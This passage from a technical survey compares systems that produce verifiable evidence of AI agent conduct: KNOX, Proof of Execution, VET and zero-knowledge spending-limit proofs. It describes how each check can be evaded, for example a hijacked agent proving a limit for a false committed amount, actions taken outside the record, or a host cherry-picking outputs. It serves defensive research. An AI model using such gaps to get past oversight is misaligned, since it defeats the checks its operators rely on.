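The three perfect scores are unsurprising because those guards make exact comparisons. The judge can make mistakes, and with the Gemma executor it let through nearly one in five illegal disclosures. The test cases were fairly simple. The legal and illegal versions differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and the person had consented, and the simulated tools returned placeholder text.

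The system-call score also depends partly on kernel filters that the hardware signature doesn't cover. The monitor alone stopped only 74 of 100 attempts, because it can't inspect calls made from inside a running tool, and the filters stopped the rest. The signature covers the virtual machine's starting state, but KNOX installs the filters later, for each prompt, so a verifier has to trust the measured software to have installed them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording the filters in a register that the hardware reports.

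An exact plan would suit the purchasing agent poorly because KNOX, like CaMeL, can't plan an order whose details depend on an invoice, so it would block even a legitimate order. Duddu and colleagues accept such blocks because KNOX is for testing, where the share of blocked actions is itself evidence. They suggest that a regulator could cap this share. That seems a weak measure by itself, since a high share could mean that attackers hijacked the agent or merely that it had to change its plans after reading something.

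The four guards together added 0.02% to 0.08% to the running time with one agent, and at most 0.42% with several. These figures exclude the judge's computation, which takes much longer than the hashing, and the overhead of the TEE. Duddu and colleagues put the TEE's overhead at under 7%, but one of the three benchmarks they cite, the H100 study by Wang and colleagues, found a loss more than twice as large.

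KNOX assumes that the attacker controls only the outside content that the agent reads, and that the planner and executor are open models from a trusted source. It also doesn't trust the host's operating system or hypervisor, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, and it doesn't protect against side channels. A company that extracted an attestation key with an interposer could therefore sign a fabricated graph.

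Within those limits, KNOX provides evidence that the right code ran, that the check covered each request and that every recorded action passed. It also provides evidence that the record of tool calls is complete, but not that the record includes everything a permitted tool may do while it runs.

### Signed records without trusted hardware

Rhodes and Kang's Proof of Execution relies on signatures from separate components instead of a TEE. It takes two inputs. A contract states what the agent may do and until when, and a replay context lists the software versions, policy, random seeds and outside data that the run used. A planner proposes an action, a gateway signs a decision to allow or deny it, and a third component, the only one that holds the credentials, carries out the action if allowed. A recorder signs each event.

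A validator then tests five invariants:

1. The run starts with a signed approval under a contract that is in force and that nobody has revoked.
2. Every action with a lasting effect refers to an earlier signed decision that allowed it and covers that type of action.
3. Nothing that follows from a refusal has a lasting effect.
4. Each record contains the hash of the one before it and a valid signature, and the sequence numbers always increase.
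5. Each record's hash of the conditions at that step matches the replay context.

If all five conditions hold, the gateway signs a certificate, which another program can require before it starts the next job. Someone may later revoke the certificate, but this doesn't change the record of what happened.

The fifth invariant lets an auditor replay the run using saved copies of tool replies instead of contacting the services again. Suppose the agent chose supplier B because of a price on B's website. If the recorder saved that page, the auditor can see the agent make the same choice again. If the agent used the page without declaring it, the five checks still pass, but the replay may lead to a different choice. Replay also requires software that always does the same thing with the same input.

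Besides the conditions already described, including an uncompromised recorder, the security argument requires a single, uncompromised gateway. The insurer therefore has to trust whoever runs the gateway and the recorder. If the firm runs both, it can sign any history it likes. An outside recorder, such as the service that stores Airlock's ledger, would make old entries harder to change, but it would record only what the gateway sent it.

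Rhodes and Kang measured a prototype on a single computer and found that it added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. This lengthened one short action by 66% but a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. A record of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days would need 330 megabytes. Saved web pages and tool replies could take 10 to 100 times as much, or 3.3 to 33 gigabytes.

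In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the validator rejected every altered record and every action recorded without the gateway's approval. Rhodes and Kang note that this result follows from the design. The trials also couldn't test actions that leave no record, because the validator would have nothing to examine.

Proof of Execution supports the claims that the check ran and that every recorded action passed. It supports completeness only if no other credentials can cause a lasting change. The replay context names the software version and the model, but no hardware attests to them, so there is no independent evidence of which code ran. Rhodes and Kang concede that if a contract permits a harmful action, that action will still receive a valid certificate.

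### Evidence when the host may lie

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host is entirely dishonest and may replace the model, invent outputs or impersonate the agent. In the paper's setting, the agent's model and tools are remote services, so the host runs only the code that builds requests and reads replies.

The agent's identity document names each service and specifies how to build its requests, how to interpret its replies, and what evidence should accompany them. The hash of this document is the agent's identity. A verifier accepts an output only if the evidence for every step is valid and the steps fit together.

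For the model API, the evidence is a web proof:

1. The host connects to the API together with a notary. Neither can complete the encrypted session alone, and only the host can read the text.
2. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange.
3. The host shows the verifier selected parts and hides secrets such as its API key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the request follows the method in the identity document.

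A TEE proxy is a faster alternative. It forwards the traffic and signs a transcript, but it can read everything, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices. It made calls take up to about 20% longer. The table gives average times for web proofs, in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | First message with a web proof | 32nd message with a web proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
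| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The slowdown exceeds threefold for four of the five models by the 32nd message, although Grigor and colleagues describe it as typically less than that. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the notary has more to process each time. The purchasing agent's slowdown might be worse, since these tests used requests of only about 500 bytes. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tried accepts at most 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, which a long invoice alone could exceed. Their own notary accepted 64 kilobytes.

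They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that publishes evidence with each trade. It used a TEE proxy for market data and web proofs for the model's decisions. An average decision took 5.80 seconds with a web proof and 4.20 seconds with a TEE proxy. The 1.6-second difference hardly matters for something as infrequent as a purchase order.

The verifier must trust the notary not to collude with the host. Splitting the notary's job among several organisations or running it inside a TEE would reduce this risk. Using a TEE made a 32-message session 12% longer. The verifier must also trust the model's provider, because a web proof shows what the API returned but not which model produced it.

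A dishonest host can still choose which outputs to reveal. Suppose the host wants supplier B to get an order, and the model picks B one time in five. If the host asks ten times, the chance of getting at least one order for B is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. It can then submit that order with genuine evidence and discard the other replies. The evidence also doesn't guarantee that an order is new, so the host could resubmit last month's order unless the supplier checks for duplicates.

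VET therefore shows that an output came from the declared services. This is related to the claim that the right code ran, but VET doesn't measure the host's software. It shows that a policy check ran, but only if the identity document lists the checker among the agent's services. It offers no evidence that the record is complete.

### Proving a rule without showing the data

The insurer may need to know that each order was within the limit without learning what the firm paid. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ERC-8354, the draft standard for private policies, uses such proofs to hide the policy while the payment stays public. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes proofs that hide the amount while the rule stays public. Gopalakrishna also describes NiyamAI, which proves that a judge model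 ran correctly while hiding its weights.

The agent first commits to the amount v, in cents, by publishing

C = vG + rH

Here r is a random number, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group in which multiplying an element by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. C reveals nothing about v, and the agent can't later claim that C stood for a different amount.

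With a limit of 50,000 cents, the agent then proves two statements:

0 ≤ v < 2³² and 0 ≤ 50,000 − v < 2³²

The verifier can itself compute the commitment to 50,000 − v as 50,000G − C. An order for $300 leaves 20,000 cents and passes. An order for $900 leaves −40,000, which is outside the range, so the agent can't produce a valid proof. The first statement also rules out the order for −$400 that got past the ordering service's rule.

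Commitments can be added together without being opened. If C₁ stands for $300 and C₂ for $200, then C₁ + C₂ stands for $500. The agent could therefore prove that the day's total is within the limit without revealing any single order. In Gopalakrishna's example, which checks one order at a time, a trading agent proves that a client's order of $7.35 million is below a cap of $10 million without giving the risk department personal data it doesn't need.

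A small gateway that contains no language model checks the proofs. It accepts only rules signed by the people responsible for policy, because a hijacked agent could otherwise register a higher limit and comply with that. Each proof is valid for one order number, one version of the rule and one number issued by the gateway, so nobody can reuse it. The gateway records the commitment and the result in a chain of hashes. An observer can still see who asked for which check and when.

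Gopalakrishna reports that a proof of a single range statement takes 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify on one virtual processor core, and is 608 bytes long. A limit needs two such statements, so the whole check should take about 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to verify, which is still negligible beside a model call. Larger sets of statements can share one proof. Sixteen 64-bit statements then fit in 928 bytes instead of 10,752, and verification takes about half as long. The system passed 11 attack experiments and 19 protocol checks, including tests with altered and reused proofs.

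Gabbay's certificates could cover rules that depend on a series of earlier results. His example is a table that lists 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, where each entry points to the one before it. A table containing only the correct answer 4 fails because it lacks the earlier entries. A day's spending could be recorded the same way, with each order pointing to the previous total. The certificate would prove that the sums were right, but not that the table listed the firm's real orders.

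### The source-integrity gap

Gopalakrishna's proofs have a similar weakness, which he calls the source-integrity gap. The proof concerns the number the agent committed to, which may be false. Suppose a hijacked agent wants to place order 17 for $900. It commits to $300, proves correctly that $300 is within the limit, and attaches the proof to order 17. The gateway approves the order because it doesn't receive the order's actual amount. He considers this gap, rather than the time needed to create proofs, the main limit on such systems.

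The gap affects other evidence too. An attested program can supply the hash of an invoice it never read. KNOX records what its tools returned but does not guarantee that the contents are true. A web proof narrows the gap for data from a website, because it shows which server sent it.

One remedy is to create the proof next to the system that holds the original record. That system signs the commitment, and the agent never handles the amount. If this isn't possible, the system can give the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment. The agent can then see the amount, but other agents can't.

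Gopalakrishna also proposes linking the proof to a TEE. A program in the TEE reads the amount and creates C. The hardware then signs a hash of C, the rule and its version, the gateway's number and the order number. The proof includes a hash of this signed attestation. Because each refers to the other, nobody can combine a genuine attestation with a proof about a different amount. The rule can specify which program measurement the gateway accepts.

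Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock signing authority whose secret anyone could work out, so the test shows that the steps work together but not that they are secure. Real hardware would add an attestation of several kilobytes and the time to check its certificates.

Even on real hardware, the attestation would show which program created the commitment, but not what data the program received. An AWS Nitro Enclave has no network connection, so all its data passes through the host. To prevent the host from inventing the amount, the program needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and the measured code must specify whose certificate it will accept. But if a clerk has entered $300 for a $900 order, the proof will still be valid.

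To enforce its own spending limit, the firm can let the ordering service see the amount and reject orders over the limit, which is simpler than using a zero-knowledge proof. A proof is worthwhile only when the party that needs assurance must not see the amount. If it uses proofs, the firm must also block any way of ordering without one, as Gopalakrishna stresses.

### The five claims compared

Each "yes" in the table depends on that system's trust assumptions. None of the systems examines what the orders achieved, so none offers evidence that the agent bought what the firm needed. KNOX's legal judge comes closest to assessing a rule's purpose, but it receives only a description of each disclosure.

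| System | Right code loaded | Check ran on this request | Recorded actions passed | Record includes every action | Rule's purpose achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Wrapper and filter code only | Yes, for one reply | No record across replies | No | No |
| KNOX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tool calls only | No |
| Proof of Execution | No | Yes | Yes | Only if no other credentials work | No |
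| VET | Shows which services replied, not what code ran | Only if the checker is a listed service | Only if the checker is a listed service | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge gateway | Tested only with mock hardware | Yes, for the committed value | Yes, for the committed values | No | No |
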